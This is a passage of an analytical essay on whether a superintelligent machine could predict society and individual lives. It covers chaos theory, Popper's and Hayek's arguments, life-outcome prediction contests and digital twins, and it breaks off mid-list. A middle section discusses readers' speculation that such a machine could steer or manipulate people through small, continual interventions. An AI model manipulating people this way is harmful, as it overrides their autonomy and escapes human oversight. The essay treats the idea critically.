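A person with a partly chaotic brain can still behave predictably. Nobody can say what a teacher will be thinking at 8:31 next Tuesday, but she will probably be in her classroom. Her alarm clock, contract and pupils will bring her there whatever she thinks on the way. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour can be predicted long in advance, and expects that behaviour to depend on processes that are not chaotic.

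The evidence of chaos is thinner for groups. AI Impacts finds the clearest case in road traffic, where flow can vary chaotically. It is sceptical of studies that report chaos in financial markets, since noise can look much like chaos and traders would exploit any pattern until it disappeared. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* counts economic and stock market models among chaotic systems, but a model can be chaotic even if the economy it describes is not.

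Nobody has shown that a whole society is chaotic in the technical sense. Researchers would need to show that small differences between two nearly identical societies grow exponentially, but they have only one history to observe. The growth rate is therefore unknown, so nobody can put real numbers into the horizon formula for a society. The rate is probably very different for tomorrow's commuting and for the next decade's wars.

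Institutions also limit the effects of many disturbances. If a shop assistant falls ill, the manager calls in another. If a rumour starts about a bank, deposit insurance gives most customers a reason to leave their money there. But institutions can magnify small differences too. In a very close election, a thousand voters who stay at home can decide who governs.

Single accidents can matter even more. Sotala repeats an example from Klein and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have gone very differently, but there seems to be no way to know how. The example makes it plausible that history sometimes depends on microscopic events, though it does not show that small errors grow exponentially all the time, as they would in a chaotic system.

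The second view could be true even if society is not chaotic, because missing information and plain chance also leave a forecaster with probabilities. The million voters who each had a 60% chance of voting were not a chaotic system, and the analyst still could not tell who would vote. But the view's claim that better measurement helps so little does depend on chaos. If disturbances mostly die out, a machine that knew people ten times better might predict much further ahead.

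### Looking again and steering

A machine could measure society again every morning, as weather services do with the atmosphere, rather than predict the whole year from one measurement. If errors double every two days, the error in tomorrow's forecast will never be more than about 1.4 times the error of today's measurement. Hibbard's machine, which talks with everybody all the time, could keep its picture of society up to date in this way. But a government that has to decide today whether to build a power station needs to know what demand will be in ten years, and cannot wait for later measurements.

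Readers who discussed *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong replied that intelligence is less about predicting the world than about changing it. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in places where the next move is under control, rather than calculating where it will be after many bounces. Another reader expected a superintelligence to make plans that work however unpredictable events turn out. Chaos can even help a machine that acts, because when small causes have large effects, tiny pushes could keep a system on a chosen course if the machine measured it precisely enough.

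Other readers answered that the machine would have to keep intervening, because the system it was steering would drift off course once the machine lost contact. A person who went on a countryside retreat might therefore escape its influence. People who did not want to be steered could also resist, or base their decisions on random numbers that the machine could not affect.

According to AI Impacts, to control people's behaviour the machine must correct deviations faster than they grow, using corrections of the same kind as the disturbances. If the brain amplifies the random motion of its own atoms, the machine would have to intervene inside the brain at the scale of atoms. If that motion averages out before it affects behaviour, the important disturbances come from outside the brain, and the machine might be able to correct them with words and pictures.

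Heninger and Johnson hope that unpredictability would make people harder to manipulate. A reader objected that people manipulate one another all the time without superintelligence. A swindler who writes to a thousand people does not need to know which of them will pay. This suggests that a machine could have much of the political and economic power that Hibbard describes while knowing only probabilities.

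Making its own forecasts come true would not show that the machine knew society in detail. A company like Omniscience could announce that a certain bicycle will sell well and then promote it until it does, without knowing how many people would have bought it otherwise. A LessWrong reader who was otherwise critical of the essay agreed that chaos rules out forecasts of a particular person's exact thoughts and behaviour days ahead, and called it "a crazy thing to expect anyway". Read literally, Hibbard's "precise answers" about individuals would require forecasts almost as exact.

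## The case that some social knowledge cannot be had in advance

Chaos limits forecasters because they cannot measure the present exactly. Some philosophers and economists have argued that forecasters also face a limit that better measurement would not remove, because part of what shapes the future does not exist yet. Next year's society will depend on ideas nobody has had yet, prices nobody has agreed on and decisions nobody has made, so a machine could not find them in even a complete record.

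### Tomorrow's discoveries

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper wanted to refute thinkers such as Karl Marx, who claimed to have found laws that govern the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the five steps of Popper's own summary:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
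2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism, Popper's name for the search for such a theory, has a mistaken aim and collapses.

McDonough's example is the economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not know what later generations would learn about producing food and limiting births.

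Popper thought the second step convincing in itself. If people knew today what they will only find out tomorrow, they would have found it out today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a man in the Stone Age who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. By the time the man has explained the rim, the spokes and the hub, he has invented the wheel himself, so no one can invent it later.

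Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that neither a human scientist nor a calculating machine can predict its own future results. Suppose a machine will find a new theorem tomorrow after 24 hours of calculation. To know the theorem today, it would have to finish the calculation today, and it would then have discovered the theorem today.

But a machine ten times as fast could do the same calculation in 2.4 hours and know the theorem long before the slower one. The proof therefore does not rule out a superintelligence predicting what people will discover. The machine might already have designed a cheap battery that human engineers will not invent until 2040, just as a mathematics teacher already knows in September what her pupils will learn that year. It would still have to work out when the engineers will invent the battery, which depends on their budgets, interests and luck. This may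 be very hard, but it involves no contradiction.

Popper's limit does apply to the machine's own future discoveries. It also applies to the discoveries of equally capable machines, because one machine could know all of another's results early only by doing the other's work as well as its own. If there were several superintelligent systems, as Hibbard expected, each would have rivals whose discoveries it could not foresee.

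The limit would matter most if the machine shared its discoveries. Society in ten years would then depend on discoveries that the machine will make in the meantime and cannot know now. A machine that kept its discoveries secret would disturb its own forecasts less. Some discoveries also require new observations, so however fast the machine thinks, it may have to wait for a drug trial to finish before it knows whether the drug works.

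Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, expect technology to make the whole universe less predictable, because it brings more things under the control of intelligent beings. Astronomers predict that Halley's Comet will next pass closest to the Sun on 28 July 2061, using methods at least as good as those behind the 1945 forecast of its 1986 return. Ćirković and Walker are still less confident in the 2061 date, because by then many countries and companies will probably be able to knock the comet off course, and someone might do so.

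Ćirković and Walker expect beings far more intelligent than humans to make the future even harder to predict. But they measure predictability by human standards, so this does not show what such beings could predict. They concede that they have no theoretical argument against advanced AI making social science much more predictive. They think it improbable, mainly because society depends on technology and nobody can predict technology with much precision.

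### How much of the future this covers

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later but do not know now, so nobody can have it now. That does not show that there will ever be any such knowledge. Similarly, a professor can't conclude that his students will get some exam questions wrong just because nobody can know an answer they don't know, since the exam may not contain any questions whose answers the students don't know.

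Mises Wire accepts that people will probably go on making discoveries that nobody foresaw, as they always have. But this conclusion rests on experience with human science, which may be a poor guide to a superintelligence. A machine that had already discovered nearly everything that could change society would face few surprises under Popper's argument. Nobody knows whether a machine could reach that point.

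A forecaster can sometimes foresee part of a discovery before anyone makes it. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. Such predictions tend to be vague, and Ćirković and Walker point out that a prediction can be true without being precise. One of them promised his students he would correctly predict 100 coin flips in a row, then predicted each time that the coin would land on either heads or tails.

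Popper accepted that social scientists can make useful predictions. McDonough notes that Popper thought economists could predict what will happen under certain conditions, such as the effect of a particular tax cut over the next year. Many questions that interest governments or investors are of this kind. The number of families who will miss a mortgage payment next month hardly depends on discoveries yet to be made. Popper's argument applies far more strongly to what work, war or family life will be like in 50 years.

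### MacIntyre's four sources

MacIntyre took over Popper's argument and made it the first of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs:

- Radical new concepts: nobody can predict the invention of something like the wheel without first having the idea of it.
- Unmade decisions: a person who has not yet decided between two jobs cannot predict which one she will take. Someone else might predict it, but that observer has undecided actions too, and these may affect her choice.
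- Strategy: people try to predict one another while keeping their own plans hidden, as generals and card players do.
- Pure chance: trivial accidents can change great events. King William III of England died after his horse stumbled, supposedly on a molehill.

MacIntyre did not think that all of social life was unpredictable. People keep to timetables, for instance, and catch more colds in winter.

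A machine with enough sensors might see the molehill. It could also outwit people who were trying to hide their plans, though perhaps not an equally capable machine. Its own future decisions are a harder problem, especially for the machine Hibbard describes, which talks with everyone. Whether a woman changes jobs next year may depend on the machine's advice, which it will not know until it has decided what to say. It could make all its decisions now and stick to them, but then it could not use anything it learned during the year. The problem would be much smaller for a machine that only watched people and never spoke to them.

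### Knowledge scattered among millions of people

Unlike Popper, who was concerned with knowledge that nobody has yet, the economist Friedrich Hayek was concerned with knowledge that somebody has but a central authority cannot get. His essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) was part of a long dispute about socialism, which *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of factories and machines, they would have no genuine market prices, so a central planner could not allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Hayek then asked how the board would get the information.

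He thought it could not. The knowledge an economy uses is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns a particular time and place. A haulier knows that a lorry will come back half empty on Thursday. A shopkeeper knows what surplus stock she could sell if a delivery failed. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that its owner cannot easily put it into words, as when a baker feels that dough is ready. By the time these people had reported what they could to the board, much of it would be out of date.

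Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both obstacles. Computers already record much of what the haulier and the shopkeeper know, and AI can learn tacit skills by studying how experts work. It can also find patterns that no person on the spot would notice, for example in fraudulent payments. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but staff at Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from sales data. As early as the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to schedule when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples.

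They also model when central control pays, and their model includes Hayek's case. If a café manager's knowledge cannot leave her head, it is more efficient for her to own the ovens, because she then has a stronger reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If AI can record and transfer that knowledge, central ownership is certain to be better in their model when

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

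Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. α is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could realise without headquarters, and λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of that effort. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, the condition holds only if λ exceeds about 12 when headquarters can process information from only 10 cafés. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, λ need only exceed about 1.2. Central ownership is better whenever the condition holds, but it can also be better when the condition fails.

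Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that people are still better at some physical tasks and at reading faces, that AI has little data on rare situations, and that unusual tastes are hard to learn. Distance can also matter. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions by itself because a radio message can take about 20 minutes to reach it. They expect such exceptions to account for a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves.

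Their model is about who should control a business. It does not show that headquarters can foresee what customers will want. Headquarters may have yesterday's sales from all 100 cafés and still know little about what people will order once a rival opens across the street.

### Choices that people have not made

Hayek's followers often stress that some economic knowledge does not exist until people choose. Martínez, who writes for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, argues that AI can analyse existing data but cannot replace the decentralised decisions that produce the data. For example, a man who has never thought of selling his house has no price in mind until a stranger makes an offer, so no machine could have found the price by searching his files or even by asking him the day before.

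His wife might still have guessed that he would refuse £300,000 and accept £400,000, although he had never considered either figure. A good enough person-level model might guess more accurately. If his answer depended on his mood that morning or on how much he liked the stranger, the model would need that information too. Whether anyone can predict a choice is therefore partly a factual question about people, which Hayek's argument does not settle.

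What the machine could know also depends on whether it plans the economy or only observes it. A planner who abolished markets would lose their prices and have to work them out some other way. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, adds that people may not report truthfully to a planner and may manipulate whatever the planner measures. A factory manager who expects a higher target next year, for example, has a reason to hide how much the factory can produce. Hibbard's machine could instead leave markets alone and watch the prices, and it would then face fewer of these problems.

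According to *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024), neither Mises nor Hayek gave a clear and conclusive argument that central planning is impossible in principle. This seems right for scattered and tacit knowledge. Hayek showed why a planning board in 1945 could not collect it, but sensors, records and AI can change what planners are able to collect.

### Sunstein's missing data

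In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein revives Hayek's argument and extends it from planning to prediction. He claims that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would become president two years later, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data rather than to randomness.

He considers the lack especially severe in complex systems, where the parts influence one another. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes his example of two people who might fall in love. Whether they do can depend on their brain chemistry, their childhoods and even the weather that morning, which affects whether they meet and what mood they are in. Each of these has its own causes, so a forecaster would need an almost endless list of facts.

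Sunstein concedes that AI might predict even this if it knew "everything about everything", but argues that nobody could actually collect or process so much information. This claim is weaker than Popper's, because no amount of data would let a machine know a discovery before making it. But it may matter just as much in practice if the missing facts include the state of every brain in a country.

Sunstein also accepts that a powerful AI could give accurate probabilities for some of these outcomes, and that the range of probabilities may narrow as AI improves, though it will stay wide for certain problems. A machine in 2006 might have given Obama a 10% chance, and that could have been the best forecast possible with the information then available. His position is therefore close to the view that a superintelligence would still have to estimate probabilities.

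### Laplace's demon and social physics

The sociologist Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, thinks enthusiasts for machine learning in social science confuse two old ambitions. One is Laplace's goal of predicting everything from the laws of nature and complete data about one moment. The other is the "social physics" of the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who looked for stable regularities in society and gave up the search for ultimate causes.

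Comte thought even regularities were not enough without a theory. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quételet had found that rates of crime, suicide and marriage hardly changed from year to year, and he summed up a population as an "average man". When Quételet called this work "social physics", Comte invented the word "sociology" to set his own project apart. Pardo-Guerra compares the output of machine learning to Quételet's average man because both are regularities without an explanation. For example, a model may use people's genes to predict how long they stay in school, and its users may then wrongly treat the genes as a cause.

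Quételet's regularities could still predict quite well, because the suicide rate usually changed little from one year to the next. Pardo-Guerra's comparison also does not rule out that a more intelligent machine could find the causes. But he gives three reasons to doubt that machine learning will transform social science, and he thinks they apply however much data researchers collect.

One reason some social knowledge cannot be had in advance is that classifications can change the people they describe. A pupil whom teachers label as gifted may start to work harder, or may stop trying, and the label then means something different. Social categories also vary between places, so a British census divides people by ethnicity differently from an American one. No instrument measures social class, so researchers have to infer it from signs such as salary, food and taste in films.

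A superintelligence could use the details of a person's life, rather than these categories, to predict what she will do. But many questions about society use these categories. "Is the working class shrinking?" has no exact answer until someone decides who belongs to the working class, and a machine could at best give a separate exact answer for each definition. Because the vagueness is in the question, greater intelligence would not remove this limit on Hibbard's "precise answers".

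Pardo-Guerra next argues that the meaning of data depends on context. He imagines a machine that prints random text until it produces a revolutionary scientific paper that nobody has written yet. A reader would probably not recognise it as revolutionary, because researchers give a paper that status by discussing it and building on it. Context also shapes the examples AI learns from. If managers have labelled some job applicants as a good "fit", a model trained on those labels learns the managers' judgement, and a million more labels would add more judgements from more settings.

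The importance of the random paper, though, depends partly on how researchers will react to it, so a machine that could predict their reactions could pick out the paper. This is much like the case of the man who has never thought of selling his house. The researchers' reactions do not exist yet, but that alone does not make them unpredictable.

Pardo-Guerra's last reason is that knowledge is more than information. Information in the engineer's sense consists of signs, whatever they mean, while he treats knowledge as an institution that a community maintains. Money is similar, since a complete description of a banknote's paper and ink would not explain why a shop accepts it. He concludes that language models process signs and cannot produce knowledge until people evaluate the results. This may be true of current models, but Hibbard's machine would talk with everyone every day and might join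 the community whose judgements make something knowledge.

Pardo-Guerra calls himself agnostic about what the new methods can achieve. He thinks a real break with existing social science would require new categories that come out of the computer analysis itself, communities able to check the resulting claims, and theories that connect the patterns to causes. None of this seems impossible for a superintelligence, although its intelligence alone could not create a community of human experts who understood its work.

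### Which limits would hold for any machine

Some of these limits would hold for any predictor, however intelligent and well informed. It could not know in advance:

- what it will itself discover later, or everything that equally capable machines will discover
- what it will decide later, as long as it leaves the decision open, or how people will behave where that depends on its decision
- the exact answer to a question whose terms have no fixed meaning.

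Other limits depend on the data and methods available:

- Hayek's scattered and tacit knowledge is out of reach only until someone finds a way to record it.
- Sunstein's missing data could in principle be collected, though perhaps never in practice.
- Pardo-Guerra's objection to patterns without causes would not apply to a machine that had found the causes.

The limits on any predictor mostly concern the machine itself, so they would grow with its influence. A machine that only observed a human society could come much closer to Hibbard's "precise answers" than one that advised everybody and kept changing the society with new inventions. How close it could come depends largely on how far people's past and present circumstances already determine the choices they have not yet made.

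## Whether a person's life can be predicted from full records

Forecasts of children's lives at fifteen have so far been poor, even when based on detailed records of their first nine years. They should have been better if people's circumstances largely decide what becomes of them. Hibbard's machine could improve on these forecasts by collecting more data if missing data is the cause, but not if the cause is chance.

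### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred co-authors, describes the best-known test, a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. Interviewers questioned the families when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also tested the children and spoke to their teachers.

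The organisers took 4,242 of these families and gave 160 teams the records up to age 9, which came to 12,942 items per family. For half of the families, the teams also received six facts from age 15:

- the child's average school grade
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- the family's material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills
- whether the family had been evicted
- whether the child's main carer had been laid off
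- whether the main carer had taken part in job training.

The teams then had to predict the same facts for families whose answers the organisers had held back. The best entry for grades had an explained variance (R²) of 0.19, and accuracy was also low for the other five outcomes (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). An R² of 0.19 means the winner's typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average grade for every child (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9). The winners also did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that an expert had picked.

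A forecast with a low R² can still be useful, especially for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the rates in the Challenge's training data as 6% for eviction and 21% for layoffs, and warns that such differences make the scores hard to compare. Suppose a model identifies a tenth of families as having a 30% risk of eviction, while everyone else's risk is about 3%. A housing charity would find a list of those families useful. But the R² would be only about 0.11, because most families on the list would keep their homes.

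The teams used many different methods, but the size of their errors depended strongly on which family they were predicting. This suggests that some families were hard for nearly every team to predict, and that a better method alone would not have helped much.

### Hundreds of outcomes

The six outcomes could have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues therefore used data on the same families to predict 484 facts from age 15, ranging from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast on school days.

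For each outcome, their program combined two ways of rescaling the data, ten ways of choosing up to 50 predictors and 17 types of model. It tried many settings for each combination and trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. With so many attempts, some model is bound to look accurate by luck, so the researchers chose the best model on one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another.

The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcome was whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent (0.63), followed by the teenager's height (0.62). Body mass index, skin colour and household income also scored above 0.5. Most of these change slowly or follow closely from something interviewers had already recorded.

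Cantrell and colleagues compared each winner with a model that used just one predictor, which the program chose automatically. The winners' median gain over these models was 0.01, and 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The gap was larger for height, where the winner scored 0.62 and a model that used only the child's sex scored 0.33. Adding a second predictor, how tall the child had been for her age at nine, raised the simpler model's score to 0.62 as well.

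These figures come from half of the sample, and the team is saving the other half for a check after peer review. The automated procedure scored about as well as the Challenge's winners on the five outcomes that both studies predicted, so it was probably not unusually weak. However, it left out the newest methods, including language models.

Some of the 484 outcomes are also hard to measure. For example, whether a teenager "appeared" nervous depends on the interviewer and the day of the interview. Scales that combine several questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the other outcomes, as we would expect if random error in single answers hides a more predictable pattern. A machine with better measurements of the outcomes would therefore score somewhat higher even if people themselves were no more predictable.

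### Three reasons the forecasts missed

Lundberg and colleagues went back to the families to find out what the models had missed. They interviewed 73 people in 40 families and deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. The interviewer did not know the child's grades or the model's prediction.

They call two children observationally identical if every recorded item about them is the same. A model has to make the same prediction for both, and the best it can do is to predict the average outcome of all such children. The error therefore splits into two parts:

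E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is a child's grade, X is the child's record and f̂(X) is the model's prediction. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which is the spread of grades among children with identical records. The second is the learning error, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the true average grade of those children. Suppose three children with identical records have grades of 2, 3 and 4, and the model predicts 3.5 for each. The average squared error is about 0.92, of which 0.67 comes from the spread of grades around their average of 3 and 0.25 comes from the gap between that average and the prediction.

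The interviews pointed to three sources of irreducible error, one of which is events that happen after the records stop. Bella had a happy childhood, but after she turned nine her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well, but in the term whose grades were being predicted, he was working in the basement, where he played video games. His average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother put a stop to the games, and his grades recovered.

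Hibbard's machine would have known of the death that day and of the video games within the week, and it could then have corrected its forecasts. But to make a correct forecast about Bella when she was nine, it would have had to predict her father's death. Sensors might have given years of warning or none, depending on the cause. Continuous observation would remove most of this error from forecasts a few weeks ahead, but probably much less from forecasts six years ahead.

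Other facts already existed when the prediction was made, but nobody had recorded them. While Lola's mother was dabbling in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents lent their address so that she could enrol at a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. A machine with a map of who helps whom, like the one Hibbard gives Omniscience, would have known about the neighbour.

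The machine could reduce the error from unrecorded facts more than any other error, but it would have to record almost everything. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The unrecorded facts included one child's wealthy mentor in another state and a gym that another child's landlord built for him in the basement.

More facts also make learning harder. With 33 yes-or-no facts, there are 2³³ possible combinations, about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. A machine with full records would therefore find nobody identical to Lola whose later grades it could look up. It would need general principles about how a kind neighbour affects a child's schooling. Whether human behaviour has such principles is also the open question in Stafford's argument about new situations.

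The third source of error is bad measurement. When asked at nine how close she felt to her mother, Hennessey chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her grade average was 1.25, but the model had predicted 2.71 because it could not tell her apart from children whose relationship with their mother was merely cool. A companion that overheard the quarrels would have a much better measure. It might still miss some of her distress, since Hennessey cried at school and the staff had no idea why.

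These explanations come from people who already knew the outcomes. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the surprises, and many children lose a parent and keep their grades up. If children react very differently to the same loss, a machine that knew about the loss would still make large errors. The interviews also cannot show how much of the unexplained variance comes from each source.

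### Irreducible with which data?

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) objects to drawing conclusions about people's lives from the description of prediction error as "irreducible". The Challenge's error was irreducible only given interviews that ended at age nine, and the same lives might be easy to predict with information that people later learn to collect.

A new kind of data can improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted both outcomes about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The essays already existed, but older methods could not extract as much information from them.

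Yan and Rahal distinguish epistemic error, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric error, which comes from pure chance. They write the true outcome as today's prediction, plus three improvements that better knowledge could bring, plus chance:

y_true = f(x_obs | y_obs)
 + [f(x_true | y_obs) − f(x_obs | y_obs)]
 + [f(x_true | y_true) − f(x_true | y_obs)]
 + [f\*(x_true) − f(x_true | y_true)]
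 + ε

Here x_obs is the information researchers have about a person, and x_true is the complete, perfectly measured information. The recorded outcome is y_obs, and the real outcome is y_true. The function f is the researchers' model, trained on the outcomes after the vertical bar. The true relationship between circumstances and outcome is f\*, and ε is chance.

As an example, take a girl whose real average at fifteen is 1.3, although the model predicted 2.7. The figures are invented.

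| Step | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model with today's data | 2.7 | |
| Measure her circumstances perfectly | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| Train the model on real grades, not on grades that pupils report | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Replace the model with the true relationship | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Add chance, such as an illness that nobody could have foreseen | 1.3 (her real average) | −0.3 |

The prediction was 1.4 points too high, and better knowledge could have removed 1.1 points of that error. For another child, one of the steps might move the prediction the wrong way.

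In a real study, the researchers would see only the 2.7 and the grade the girl reported. To find the numbers in between, they would need perfect data and a perfect model. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know how close a forecast is to the final limit, and that researchers should report only how predictable an outcome is with present data and technology.

If this argument is right, the Challenge does not disprove Hibbard's claim, but the argument is not evidence for the claim. The last step in the table could just as well be −1.2 as −0.3. Yan and Rahal themselves accept that some outcomes may be genuinely random and that some data may be impossible to collect. They also expect chance to matter more over longer periods, so a person's vote at the next election should be easier to predict than her vote three elections from now.

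### What national registers add

Several countries keep registers that record every resident's jobs, income, family and address for decades. These are the closest thing to full records that researchers can use for a whole population. An early model built on such records was Denmark's life2vec, which treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that life2vec's makers trained it on the records of six million Danes and showed that such sequences help to predict deaths and other outcomes.

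A Dutch contest has since compared this approach with simpler ones. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. The data came from registers covering almost 6 million people, in many cases back to 1995, and from a much smaller survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people, which asked about topics such as health, values and whether people wanted children.

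The organisers scored the entries by F1, which combines recall (the share of new parents that a model found) and precision (the share of the people it picked who became parents). A perfect score is 1.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Data | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Basic facts, such as age, partner, children and education | 0.19 |
| Registers | Sequence model of the life2vec type | 0.57 |
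| Registers | Language model trained on life histories written as text | 0.57 |
| Registers | Best entry, a combination of decision trees | 0.59 |
| Survey | Basic facts | 0.25 |
| Survey | Whether and when people intended to have a child | 0.64 |
| Survey | Best entry, also a combination of decision trees | 0.76 |

Among 1,000 Dutch people of this age, about 150 had a child in those three years. The best register model would pick out about 175 people, of whom 96 had a child, and miss the other 54 parents. This is far better than predictions from the basic facts, but nowhere near a precise answer about each person.

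The survey scores are somewhat inflated because more people in the survey had children (22%, versus 15% in the registers). When Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the best survey model's score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's. The survey model also made smaller errors on the same group of people.

A small survey that asked people about their plans did at least as well as decades of official records on millions of people. Adding more people to the register data hardly helped beyond about 100,000. When the researchers gave the survey model the register model's forecasts as an extra input, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68. This gain is a reason to expect more from Hibbard's machine, which could both read the records and ask people what they want. The registers in the contest also left out medical treatment, which the machine might have data on.

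Sivak and colleagues then estimated how well anyone could predict births if the only remaining uncertainty came from human reproduction. They simulated people whose age, partner and intentions were fully known. Each month, a couple who wanted a child had some chance of conceiving, and each pregnancy had some chance of ending in a birth. Some couples who did not want a child had one because contraception failed. The best possible F1 was 0.96 for the registers and 0.94 for the survey if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births. If it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, the limits fell to 0.88 and 0.86.

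Yan and Rahal's objection applies to these limits too, since a machine that monitored people's bodies might predict some conceptions that the simulation treats as chance. Sivak and colleagues accept this, but they think such predictions would take data on individual cycles and cells that will probably never be available. But their simulated couples never split up, changed their minds or lost their jobs, and chance in those parts of life could lower the real limit well below 0.86. Better data could therefore improve on the best models by at most the gap between them and the simulated limit.

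Newer models have made more progress on a different task. Liu and colleagues took a language model that already knew a lot about the world from text and trained it further on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German household survey. Given the start of someone's history, it had to name the next recorded event and the person's age at the time:

| Model | Right event | Right event and age |
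|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |

LifeSentence was only slightly better than the decision trees at predicting what would happen next, but more than twice as good at predicting both what would happen and when. Some of these events are easy to predict. For example, the next event after someone starts military service is almost always finishing it. When the next event was the person's death, LifeSentence predicted it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for XGBoost. When LifeSentence missed a death, it nearly always predicted a medical diagnosis instead. The test also assumes that something is about to enter the record, which a forecaster in real life would not know.

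Researchers have also started to turn registers into text. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) reports that this avoids the problem of inconsistent codes in the Swedish records, and that even compact language models can use the text to predict who will move house. But in the Dutch contest the language model did slightly worse than decision trees, so writing a life as text does not reliably improve predictions.

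### A test with continuous observation

None of these studies had data nearly as complete as Hibbard had in mind. The American interviewers visited every few years, and registers contain mainly what officials need to know. A better test would follow several thousand volunteers and add one kind of data at a time, perhaps health records first, then messages, then daily conversations with an assistant. After each addition, a model would make forecasts for fixed dates, and the researchers would keep them sealed until those dates had passed.

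Researchers would need to measure separately how accuracy changes with the amount of data and with the time left until the outcome. If forecasts of grades six years ahead start at an R² of 0.2 and climb towards 1 as researchers add data, then the poor results of the Challenge came mostly from missing information, and Hibbard was right about individuals. But if the six-year forecasts level off at 0.4, while forecasts made a month before the end of term reach 0.95, then the machine would know people's lives in detail as they happened but could not predict them far ahead.

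If accuracy stayed level as many new kinds of data were added, chance would become the more likely explanation for the remaining errors. This would not be final proof, because the next kind of data might still raise accuracy. The researchers would also have to keep the forecasts from the volunteers, since someone who learned that she was expected to fail might work harder.

Births show why the two measurements have to be separate. A machine that knew of every pregnancy could name nearly everyone who will become a parent in the next few months. For births in the third year, it would have to predict pregnancies that have not begun, including some by people who have not yet met their partners.

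## Whether AI models of particular people capture the person or the average

The models that predicted grades and births each answered one question about a person. Hibbard's machine would have a model of her that could answer any question, even one she had never been asked. Digital twins are the closest existing models, and researchers disagree about whether a twin captures the individual or mostly the average person.

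### How researchers build and score a twin

The best-known twins are the ones from Park's research at Stanford. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, describe the work, and they have since revised the paper with a newer model. They worked with 1,052 people, in four steps:

1. An AI interviewer held the two-hour interview. The transcripts average about 6,500 words.
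2. The person answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances) and a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments.
3. The researchers put the transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer the same questions as that person would. The model never saw the person's own answers to those questions.
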